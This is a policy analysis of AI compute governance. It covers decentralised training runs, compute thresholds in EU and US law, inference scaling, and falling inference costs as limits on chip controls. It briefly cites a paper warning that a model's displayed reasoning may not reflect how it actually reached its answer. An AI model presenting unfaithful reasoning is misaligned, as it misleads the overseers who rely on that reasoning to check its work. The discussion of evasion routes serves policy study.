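Pluralis-8B matters more for its hardware, since most of the machines that trained it had consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day training run on 330 machines, during which machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralised H100 cluster.

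No run larger than Covenant-72B seems to have finished in the second half of 2026. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post on a blockchain company's blog, reported that the part of Bittensor that had produced Covenant-72B planned to train a far larger model. That summer, it produced a model with 10 billion parameters. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, participants competed for 70 days to improve on the best version so far, and 203 of 2,163 attempts succeeded. A rule based on total training compute would have to specify whether to count the compute used in failed attempts.

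### Can decentralised training catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that frontier training runs were about a thousand times larger than the largest decentralised runs. It found that decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised runs can keep growing this fast for that long, and does not expect them to catch up before 2030.

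The 2026 runs support that doubt. Twentyfold growth from Consilience 40B would have meant a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026, but Covenant-72B reached less than a tenth of that. The gap to the frontier may even have grown, since Grok 4 dates from 2025 and developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train their newest models.

The difference in speed may also be larger than Epoch AI thought. It estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than the largest data centres. At that speed, the run would have taken six days. The batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply that it took about 80 days, at around 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, or about 4,000 times slower than the largest data centres.

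Epoch AI considers bandwidth a solvable problem and the supply of chips the main limit. To estimate how many chips volunteers might contribute, it uses Folding@home, in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, that network could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's training total. Kryś and colleagues caution that such figures don't translate directly to AI training, which uses computers very differently.

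Payment could attract more hardware than volunteering does. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which Epoch AI says would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, capable of a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these two comparisons, it concludes that decentralised runs might grow by another 50 to 5,000 times, and that growth at the present rate could last three to six years. But at the present rate of 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Catching up with the frontier after five and a half years would require an increase of about 14-million-fold.

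Cost is also an obstacle. At Cruz's figure of $50 an hour for an eight-B200 server, training Covenant-72B cost roughly $1.6 million. Using the same method at the scale of Grok 4 would cost about $1.7 billion, before any loss from using more sites. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading start-ups in the field had raised a total of about $145 million.

Regulators may still be unable to control smaller models through data centres. Epoch AI argues that decentralised projects set a lower limit on the size of model that data-centre rules can control. By that reasoning, the limit is now near 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of the threshold in the revoked US executive order, and it will rise as more people join these projects and chips improve.

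### Will monitoring fail?

The policy writer Dean Ball argued in autumn 2024 that splitting runs would undermine rules based on compute. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he observes that KYC proposals usually exempt customers below a set amount of compute, because checking everyone would be a huge burden. Anyone who wants to avoid the checks can then see from the published limit how small to make each part of a run. Ball expects decentralized training to improve because nearly everyone in AI would benefit. Large companies are short of power, universities and start-ups are short of chips, and Chinese developers face export controls.

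He was also unsure in 2024 whether a run could cross data centres with different owners or mix different kinds of chip. Both have since proved possible on a small scale. Dozens of parties supplied the servers for Covenant-72B. Avraham and colleagues found, in tests on a model with a billion parameters, that training tolerated up to tenfold differences between machines.

Mueller, quoted by Ansari, objects more broadly that AI compute is "just distributed computing". On this view, a government could control it only by controlling all computing infrastructure, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. The argument would be strong if any collection of computers could train a frontier model, but for now a developer needs a vast number of specialised chips, which few organisations have.

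Compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz replied in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (March 2025) that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, even if they spread it over many places. They argued that governments can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up, and that cloud companies could pool their records to catch a run divided among them. A private network of large sites would also need fibre-optic cables, which are hard to lay in secret.

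This argument is convincing for distributed training by a known company, but less so for buyers who are already hiding, such as chip smugglers. Low-communication training could make smuggled chips more valuable, because their owners would no longer have to gather them all at one site for a large run.

Kryś and colleagues nonetheless expect export controls to remain useful, because low-communication methods let a developer spread its chips across sites without reducing the number it needs. The leading companies can also adopt any improvement themselves. Limits on the links between sites look less promising. Ansari cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that restricting networks is of "increasingly questionable" use, because large-scale training can now work with a hundredth of the bandwidth. Links within a server still matter for methods like the one behind Covenant-72B, in which eight chips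 had to jointly hold the model. Kryś and colleagues suggest giving these internal links and memory more weight in export rules.

Reinforcement learning may suit scattered machines better than pre-training, as Transformer also acknowledged, because the servers that write practice answers need updated parameters only occasionally. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2, and writing the answers took four times as much compute as learning from them. But Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a finished model that Alibaba released, and later tests cited by Kryś and colleagues suggest that INTELLECT-2 was slightly worse than the original. The company trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised cluster.

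### Registries, whistleblowers and open networks

A regulator that can't rely on finding large buildings can keep track of the chips and the people instead. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 MIRI paper, assesses how feasible it would be to evade the rules by dispersing training and recommends countermeasures including chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting.

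A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, from the first sale onwards. Spreading chips over more sites would not change an owner's registered total, and inspectors could visit a sample of the addresses to check that the chips are there. Each server used to train Covenant-72B would have been powerful enough to require registration under MIRI's draft agreement, which sets the threshold at the equivalent of 16 H100s. The registry's weak points would be chips sold before it began, smuggled chips and consumer graphics cards. Consumer cards are the least worrying of these at present, since a run of 10^26 FLOP would take nearly 4,000 times the compute used for Pluralis-8B.

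Whistleblowers become more useful as a secret operation grows, because people have to buy, install and repair the machines at every site. Rewards like those in the bill the Senate passed in May 2026 could persuade one of these people to come forward. A single informant could reveal that seemingly unconnected sites belong to the same run.

Regulators can find today's decentralised runs without either tool, because the developers recruit participants in public. Anyone, including a regulator, could join Covenant-72B, and its developers counted the participants from the blockchain's records. A developer who wanted secrecy would have to give up open recruitment and obtain all the chips alone or with a few trusted partners.

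Stopping an open run is harder than finding it, but current open runs still depend on central services. Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company, and a validator decided which updates to use. In Pluralis-8B, no participant holds the full set of parameters, but a single service admits new machines, and Avraham and colleagues describe other services hosted by Pluralis that save the model's progress and monitor the run. A court order against these companies could interrupt training but might not end it, because the developers of Covenant-72B have published intermediate versions of the model, and anyone with enough chips could continue from one of them.

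## Do training-compute thresholds still pick out the most capable models?

A regulator that can find a large training run still needs a rule about which runs matter. Most lawmakers have set a threshold in FLOP, assuming that the models with the most training compute are also the most capable. That assumption was safer when developers improved their models mainly by making training runs larger. Many models now also do better when they spend more compute on each question (inference scaling), and a training threshold doesn't count that compute.

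### The laws

Four training-compute thresholds have shaped the debate:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Developers had to report training runs to the government |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and secure it |
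| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents, with more duties for companies above $500 million in revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developers must have safety plans and report incidents |

California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the bill combined the 10^26 threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million, but the governor vetoed it.

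The EU has the lowest threshold of the four and the widest powers to enforce it. By the earlier arithmetic, about 2,900 H100s would reach its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and Grok 4 used about 50 times that much compute. The EU duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate developers or order them to correct a breach until 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

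EU law only presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable. The developer can try to rebut this presumption with benchmark results or forecasts, but has to supply the evidence. It cannot argue that its safeguards have made a capable model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of meeting the duties on developers of such models. The Commission can also designate a small model below the threshold if it learns of the model and finds that its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

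### What counts as training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should calculate a model's total training compute. The guidelines are not binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

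Developers generally have to count all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters. It also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

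The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning, but they seem to cover all of it, because learning from practice answers updates the parameters and the answers themselves are private data that a model wrote for training. If the developer discards half of the answers, counting only the parameter updates would leave out 40% of the reinforcement learning compute, by the earlier rule of thumb. GovAI also relays a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4, in which case counting only pre-training would have missed about half of the combined compute.

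Developers don't have to count the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because nobody can reliably tell such data from other public text. They can also leave out compute used for safety tests and for experiments that only inform the researchers. The same applies to training reward models, which score practice answers, and to training a "parent" model whose abilities the developer distils into another model.

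The exemption for parent models could be important. Suppose a parent with 200 billion active parameters, trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, generates a trillion tokens to train a student with 20 billion parameters. Generating these tokens takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the student on ten trillion tokens, including these, takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The total of 1.6 × 10^24 is less than a sixth of the EU threshold, although the parent's training compute was 50 times the threshold. The Commission might still treat a student from the same developer as part of the parent's life cycle, because it interprets "model" broadly. That argument would not apply to a different company that distilled the parent's answers.

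When the original developer continues to train a model, the new compute counts toward the model's total. When another company modifies the model, that company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot learn or estimate the original figure, and the Act presumes that the original model carries systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

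The Commission concedes that few modifications are this large, but smaller ones can matter too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the extra training that lets a model benefit from longer reasoning can take very little compute and still improve its performance considerably. A company could therefore make somebody else's model much better at reasoning without taking on any duties for the result.

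The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way in a developer's estimate, so a developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took slightly more than 10^25. Every operation counts the same regardless of numerical precision, so training in 8-bit arithmetic does not lower the count. The developer must make the estimate before pre-training starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission can therefore learn about a model months before its release, which would not be possible if it relied on tests of the finished model.

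### The case for a first filter

Lawmakers relied on a defence of thresholds published in 2024 by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. *Training Compute Thresholds* argued that training compute was the best available first filter for identifying models that deserved a closer look, and that other evidence would then show what the developer needed to do.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which Heim co-wrote, gives the practical reasons for using training compute. It broadly tracks performance, developers can estimate it in advance, and others can check it afterwards. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small companies. The article recommends treating the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a procedure for updating it.

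In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Small models kept outperforming older, larger ones as developers found better data and methods, so she expected a fixed compute threshold to soon select the wrong models.

Neither paper could take account of OpenAI's o1, which came out in September 2024. o1 wrote a long chain of reasoning before it answered. Its scores in a mathematics competition rose with the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning and with the compute the model used on each problem. Hooker had already pointed out that thresholds miss techniques that improve a model after training. After o1, this became the main argument against thresholds.

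### Trading training for inference

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, made that argument in February 2025 in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He offers a rule of thumb for comparing a model that reasons at length with one that has had more pre-training. It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

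A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference should perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP. This is because four orders of magnitude of extra inference are equivalent to 2.8 orders of pre-training. Ord rounds the result to 10^27 FLOP, at which point a model trained with a tenth of the EU threshold would match one trained with 100 times the threshold.

The 0.7 figure is based on earlier research, which found that ten times as much inference often helps as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, or 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude. Across that range, the model in Ord's example would perform like one trained with 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

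Using 10,000 times as much inference is practical for one question but not for every question users ask. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on about eight trillion tokens takes 10^24 FLOP. If the model's ordinary answer has 1,000 tokens, 10,000 times as much inference means generating ten million. One H100 at 10% utilisation could do the arithmetic in a little over an hour, ignoring the extra computation for attention over long contexts. A company would need about 47,000 H100s to give a million such answers a day.

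Ord therefore expects the first threat to come from people who scale up inference enormously for a few important tasks. GovAI, which published his revised version in October 2025, gives the example of someone seeking the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. That person needs good answers to only a few questions, and with inference scaling, more models could supply them.

A model may not be able to make use of ten million tokens. Ord acknowledged that many techniques reach a plateau, where more inference doesn't help until researchers find a better method, but he thought developers were raising these plateaus quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, on a set of visual puzzles.

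He softened his conclusion between February, when he wrote of inference scaling "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, and October, when he wrote only that it would "complicate" the strategy. The October version adds that models above a threshold can use inference scaling too, so the most capable models will probably still be ones with large training runs. That supports using a threshold to identify the most capable models, but it does not show that models below the threshold are harmless.

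### How far the exchange goes

Ord's rule is a rough extrapolation from older studies. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested it against results for recent models. He did the work on a fellowship at MIRI, whose draft treaty relies on training thresholds.

He matched published test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The four main tests covered graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics, expert questions from many fields, and reasoning over long documents. He sorted the results into eight groups by the number of tokens the model had written and averaged the ten best scores in each group. He repeated this for models with similar amounts of training compute, and for models released in the same half-year.

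In every release period, scores levelled off as token counts rose. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token count, and the best scores required a lot of both training compute and tokens.

Ruiloba Portilla estimated the exchange rate from the number of tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the test, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He mistakenly gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. The second figure is 14.4 times the first, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

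At Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate, each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth about 0.7 orders of training compute. Ord's rule implies the same rate. The corrected figure is 0.86, which makes inference a slightly better substitute for training.

Counting tokens also overstates how much compute the smaller models use, because they do less arithmetic per token. Under the usual approach to efficient training, a model trained with ten times the compute is about 3.2 times as large. If the models in this comparison were trained that way, the smaller model would use only about 4.5 times as much inference compute to process 14.4 times as many tokens.

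Ord and Ruiloba Portilla roughly agree on the exchange rate between training and inference compute, but disagree about how far it extends. Ord's example requires the rate to hold across three orders of magnitude of training compute, whereas Ruiloba Portilla measured it across one, at a score well below what the best models now reach. He concludes that plateaus limit how much extra inference can improve a small model, which weakens Ord's example. He still wants regulators to allow for some gain from inference when they set a threshold.

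The plateaus are less certain than they look. Each point on his curves averages a different set of models, so the curves do not show where any one model stops improving. A curve may flatten partly because the models that write the most tokens use them inefficiently. Models with more training compute also tend to be newer, so some of their advantage may come from better methods. The number of tokens at which scores peaked has also grown over time on most of the tests.

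The data also leave out repeated sampling, in which a user generates many answers and keeps the best. When answers can be checked reliably, such as by running a program to see if it fails, thousands of attempts might get a small model well past its usual plateau. Ruiloba Portilla lists this as a question for future work. The evidence against Ord's example is therefore weakest for uses close to the one that worries him.

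Comparing two OpenAI models avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much compute to train. Users can set how long each model reasons. The larger model scored higher at every setting, but the benefit of extra reasoning varied by task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much as the smaller model's for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, the smaller model's score rose more.

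In general, the larger model made better use of extra tokens on the harder tests. Ruiloba Portilla writes in his conclusion that inference substitutes for training most effectively on hard, long tasks, but his data and his own summary suggest the opposite. If the pattern holds for other models, small ones will have the most trouble catching up on long, difficult projects, which probably include the most dangerous uses. However, results from two models and a handful of tests are weak evidence for a general law.

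Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is about half the EU threshold and a twentieth of California's. This training compute figure stays the same however long a user lets the model reason.

### Inference that produces training data

Ord's second case is inference done before a model's release. A developer can let a model reason at length, keep its best answers and train the next model on them. This is easiest where software can check the answers, but the developer could also have a model write many essays, edit them over several rounds and keep the best.

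When a developer repeats this cycle many times, researchers call it iterated distillation and amplification. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go this way in 2017. Given a position, its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. The program then played 25,000 games against itself, running the network thousands of times to look ahead before moving. This search was the amplification step, and it made the program play better but much more slowly. In the distillation step, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the results of the games. The improved network then guided the search in the next round.

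After 40 days of training and 29 million games, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. The network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, reached 3,055, about the level of a professional. Training had put into the parameters much of the ability that once required a lot of compute during inference.

For a language model, long reasoning would take the place of search. The developer would train a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, then let that model reason at length and repeat the process. Ord thinks this might not work, because most questions lack a measure of success as clear as winning a game of Go, and because the improvement might soon stop or require ever larger models. In October 2025 he noted that no laboratory was known to have made it work.

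Ruiloba Portilla found only indirect evidence of such a loop. Models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, and the price of inference has fallen steeply. Both trends make it cheaper to generate training data. But developers also want small models because they are cheap to serve to customers, so the trends do not show that anybody is running such a loop.

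Thresholds work better for inference that generates training data. Developers run it before release and can keep it inside large clusters, although the servers need not be in one place. The EU counts this compute toward the training total if the data are private, so more of this inference brings more models above the threshold.

Developers can still reduce the total through the exemption for parent models. Compute accumulates when a developer keeps training the same model from round to round, but a developer that distils each round into a fresh model might argue that the compute used to train all the earlier models no longer counts. The guidelines do not settle how the Commission would treat such a chain.

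Ord points out that EU oversight depends on a developer placing its model on the EU market, so a company could improve its models through many rounds before outsiders know. The duty to notify the Commission early narrows this gap for models the developer plans to release. The Commission also counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as use in processes essential to providing a service to others. A model that a company uses only for its own research could still go undisclosed. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose what their best systems can do now and how they plan to improve them.

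### The same ability for less compute

Thresholds would lose accuracy even if nobody used more inference. Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so a given level of ability takes less compute each year. The time it takes for the requirement to fall tenfold follows from the yearly improvement:

Years = log 10 ÷ log(yearly improvement factor)

A tenfold drop in the compute needed for a fixed level of ability takes about 2.1 years if that compute falls threefold a year, and about 1.3 years if it falls sixfold a year.

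If a model would have needed 10^25 FLOP to train in June 2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act, a developer could match it by December 2026 with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP at the slower rate, or about 10^23 at the faster one. The Commission starts to treat models as general-purpose at 10^23 FLOP.

Not every developer benefits at these rates. Covenant-72B, trained over the internet in 2026, used a little over half as much compute as Llama 2 70B did in 2023 to reach a similar score on a test of general knowledge. If efficiency had improved threefold each year, it would have needed only about 5% as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Training over the internet adds overhead, and this is only one test, but a small group evidently cannot count on having the leading developers' methods.

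The companies with the largest clusters also use better methods, which they apply to build stronger models. The most capable models can therefore still be ones trained with very large amounts of compute, even as models below the threshold gain the capabilities that once worried lawmakers.

How a regulator should respond depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to select the most capable models of the day has to rise as training runs grow. One meant to catch every model that could, say, help design a pathogen has to fall as methods improve, so a single number can't serve both purposes for long.

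The AI Act's definitions refer to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to change over time. By this standard, the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP already looks low beside Grok 4's 5 × 10^26, and the Commission has the power to adjust it. But the Act's duties concern risks to health, safety and security, which do not shrink when another company builds a stronger model.

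Lowering the threshold would sacrifice one of its main advantages, which is that it applies to few developers. At 10^23 FLOP, it would cover training runs that 29 H100s (four servers) could finish in 100 days, and many universities have that much hardware.

### Capability tests and company size

*The Inference Gap*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, identifies three weaknesses in rules that focus on training. The first is Ord's point that a developer can combine a training run below the threshold with heavy inference to get abilities close to the frontier. The second is that safety tests before release use a fixed amount of inference, while users may later let the model reason for longer. The third is that companies often hide a model's reasoning, and the reasoning they do show does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. The paper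 argues that agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, make all three weaknesses worse.

Changing the threshold would help only with the first problem, because a model far above 10^26 FLOP can also be more capable than its tests suggested. The paper recommends testing models with different amounts of inference, which is sound as long as somebody decides the largest amount to test. It also recommends keeping records of models' reasoning in regulated uses, but these would be less useful because the paper itself cautions that written reasoning may not always be faithful.

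The threshold could instead include inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including it in any measure of performance, because developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. Ord sees a serious difficulty with writing this into law. A training threshold applies to a model however it is used, but whether a model crossed a combined threshold would depend on how somebody used it on a given day, so the developer could not know in advance.

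Regulators also lack the tools to enforce such a rule. Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had worked out a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute. FlexHEG, an early hardware design, would let chips report their calculations and prove that they had not carried out certain operations. It might eventually work for inference, but no such chips are in use.

Ord also considers a double threshold, which would cover all models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above 10^24 if their developers had trained them to use a lot of inference. He worries that this would be complicated and make the cutoff less clear. It may also have become pointless. Training models to reason is now routine, so the double threshold would be close to a single one at 10^24, which 290 H100s could reach in 100 days.

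Capability tests avoid these calculations by measuring what a model can do. GovAI suggests that regulators could rely more on such tests, provided the testers allow for a lot of inference. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, already requires them to take inference into account. The Commission could also designate a model based on its capabilities. According to GovAI, California could not make the same change under SB 53.

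Tests also have limits. They require a finished or nearly finished model, so they come too late to decide whether a training run should go ahead. A poor result may mean only that the testers did not find the right way to prompt the model. Somebody also has to choose which of a large and growing number of models to test. A compute threshold is an easy way to choose, so thresholds and tests work better together than either does alone. Crossing the threshold would only trigger testing, and regulators would also need other triggers, such as a surprising benchmark score or a report from outside researchers.

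Another option is to place duties on the company that develops the models. Dean Ball, who had predicted the fall of compute thresholds, and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper. GovAI cites it as a possible answer to the lack of transparency about internal models. A rule that covers the whole company applies however the company divides its compute between training and inference, and whether or not it distils one model into another. It can also cover models the company never releases.

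Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. Illinois's SB 315 includes a revenue test, and California uses one to decide which developers have the fullest duties under SB 53. But revenue is a weak indicator of how capable a developer's models are. A start-up with rich investors can train a powerful model before it has earned much, and a state-backed laboratory may never need customers. Spending on research or compute would be a better indicator for such developers, although outsiders would find it harder to verify.

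Company-based rules also become less effective once a developer has published a model's parameters. Even if the developer has met every duty, the rules don't cover someone who downloads gpt-oss-120b and lets it reason for a week, because that person has no revenue to report and has not trained a model.

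## How far does cheap inference put capable models out of reach of chip controls?

Chip controls could still limit what people do with a capable downloaded model if running it took a lot of restricted hardware. How much it takes depends on how fast inference gets cheaper and how much memory the model needs.

### How fast the price falls

Researchers measure how fast inference prices are falling by choosing a test score and tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI did this in 2025 for six benchmarks and found that the price per token had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, with a median of 50.

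Price per token can understate the cost of using reasoning models, because they generate far more tokens than other models, so Epoch AI excluded them. Ruiloba Portilla multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it generated to calculate the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of tests. That cost fell 73-fold a year at the median of the score levels he examined. An average weighted toward the better-measured trends was about 32,000-fold, because the trend at one score level started from o1, which was very expensive to run. Without that level, the average was 27-fold.

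In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group found that prices fell much more slowly, by five to ten times a year. They also measured the cost of running whole tests, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They give three reasons for the gap with Epoch AI: they count the extra tokens that reasoning models write, leave out the technology's earliest years, and have almost ten times as many models per test. The second reason is doubtful, because Epoch AI's median rose to 200-fold when it dropped the data from before 2024. Another possible reason is that prices fell more slowly after early 2025, when Epoch AI's data end.

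Epoch AI's newer estimate is closer to MIT's. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question less than 18 months later, a roughly 725-fold fall. That is about 80-fold a year, six times Epoch AI's average, so it is an extreme case.

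The fall in costs also seems to be slowing. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi* (in Turkish) reports Epoch AI's finding that costs fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years. Sustained for a year, those rates would reduce costs 75-fold and 4.7-fold. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* says that Epoch AI tracked costs only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier values.

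The slowest estimated price decline comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matched 21,024 posted prices to a scale of model capability and found that the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). The data do not establish that the price per completed task fell.

Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while the other estimates follow the cheapest model that is good enough. The other estimates are more useful here because someone trying to get around chip controls can pick the cheapest adequate model. For his per-task figures, Zhu had to apply token counts from mid-2026 to earlier months, and the figures include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs. He concludes that these figures cannot test Epoch AI's result.

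A ten-thousandfold fall is a helpful yardstick, because Ord's example of inference scaling used 10,000 times the usual inference. After such a fall, that amount would cost as much as one ordinary answer does today. It takes four times as long as a tenfold fall, so the formula used earlier for training efficiency gives these times:

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Fall per year | Years to fall 10,000-fold |
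|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla | Running a collection of tests | 73-fold | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI (2025) | Tokens from the cheapest adequate model | 50-fold | 2.4 |
| Roodman | Reaching a given test score | 13-fold | 3.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running one test | 5- to 10-fold | 4.0 to 5.7 |
| Zhu | Tokens at constant quality, all models | 1.7-fold | 18 |

Any of these trends could end sooner. The best-supported estimates are probably those in which the cost of a task falls 5- to 13-fold a year, since they account for the number of tokens used and cover many models.

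### Price and computing power

Chip controls limit access to computing power. The computing power needed for a given level of performance falls more slowly than the price, because prices also fall when sellers compete and chips get cheaper. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which leave little room for a markup because any company can serve them. The cost of running a test on those models fell about 4.6-fold a year. After adjusting for hardware costs, which fall by about 30% a year, they found that the computing power needed fell about 3.2-fold a year.

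If that figure is right, an operator with a fixed set of chips can do about three times as much work of the same quality each year as the year before, and a ten-thousandfold gain would take nearly eight years. The 90% interval is wide, from 1.5 to 6.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same estimate and names two further causes of falling prices, distillation and training a small model for longer than usual. Both reduce the compute needed for inference by using more in training, so the fall in prices depends partly on large clusters that a regulator can see.

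Most of the savings also come from new models. In Zhu's data, the posted prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. Someone who keeps the same downloaded model gains from cheaper chips and better inference software, but has to download a newer model to get most of the improvement. If developers stopped publishing parameters, that improvement would slow sharply for people who depend on downloads.

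Tabarrok argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the leading companies' models are getting cheaper too. Lower prices give ordinary customers a good reason not to download an open model. They matter less to someone who wants to avoid a company's refusals and records, since OpenAI still controls a cheap model that runs on its servers.

### What hardware a downloaded model needs

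A computer has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory:

Memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually train models with one or two bytes per parameter. For inference, they can often round the parameters to 4 bits, or half a byte, with little loss of quality. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b with most of its parameters already in a 4-bit format.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Memory at about 4 bits (gigabytes) | Hardware that can hold it |
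|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 11 | A gaming card with 16 gigabytes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 60 | One H100 with 80 gigabytes |
| A model of about a trillion parameters | 1,000 | 525 | One server with eight H100s (640 gigabytes) |

The trillion-parameter model takes slightly more than 500 gigabytes because such formats also store scaling factors and keep some parameters at higher precision. At one byte per parameter, it needed thirteen H100s. The rounding therefore lets it fit on one server instead of two and leaves more than 100 gigabytes for the caches that store each conversation.

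A trillion-parameter model fits on one server with eight H100s, which is below existing and proposed chip limits. The November 2026 export rule lets restricted companies rent up to 757 H100s at a foreign data centre without a licence, enough for 94 such servers. Even MIRI's draft agreement, the strictest proposal, would require registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, the equivalent of two servers.

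Some capable models can run without an AI chip. gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, or about 2.6 gigabytes at 4 bits. A desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of ordinary memory could hold the whole model. If that memory delivered 90 gigabytes per second, the computer could write at most about 35 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. Long prompts would be slow to process, but a patient user could run the model without export-restricted hardware.

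### How far behind are downloadable models?

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models that run on a consumer graphics card lag behind the frontier by a year or less. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold about 50 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with room left for caches.

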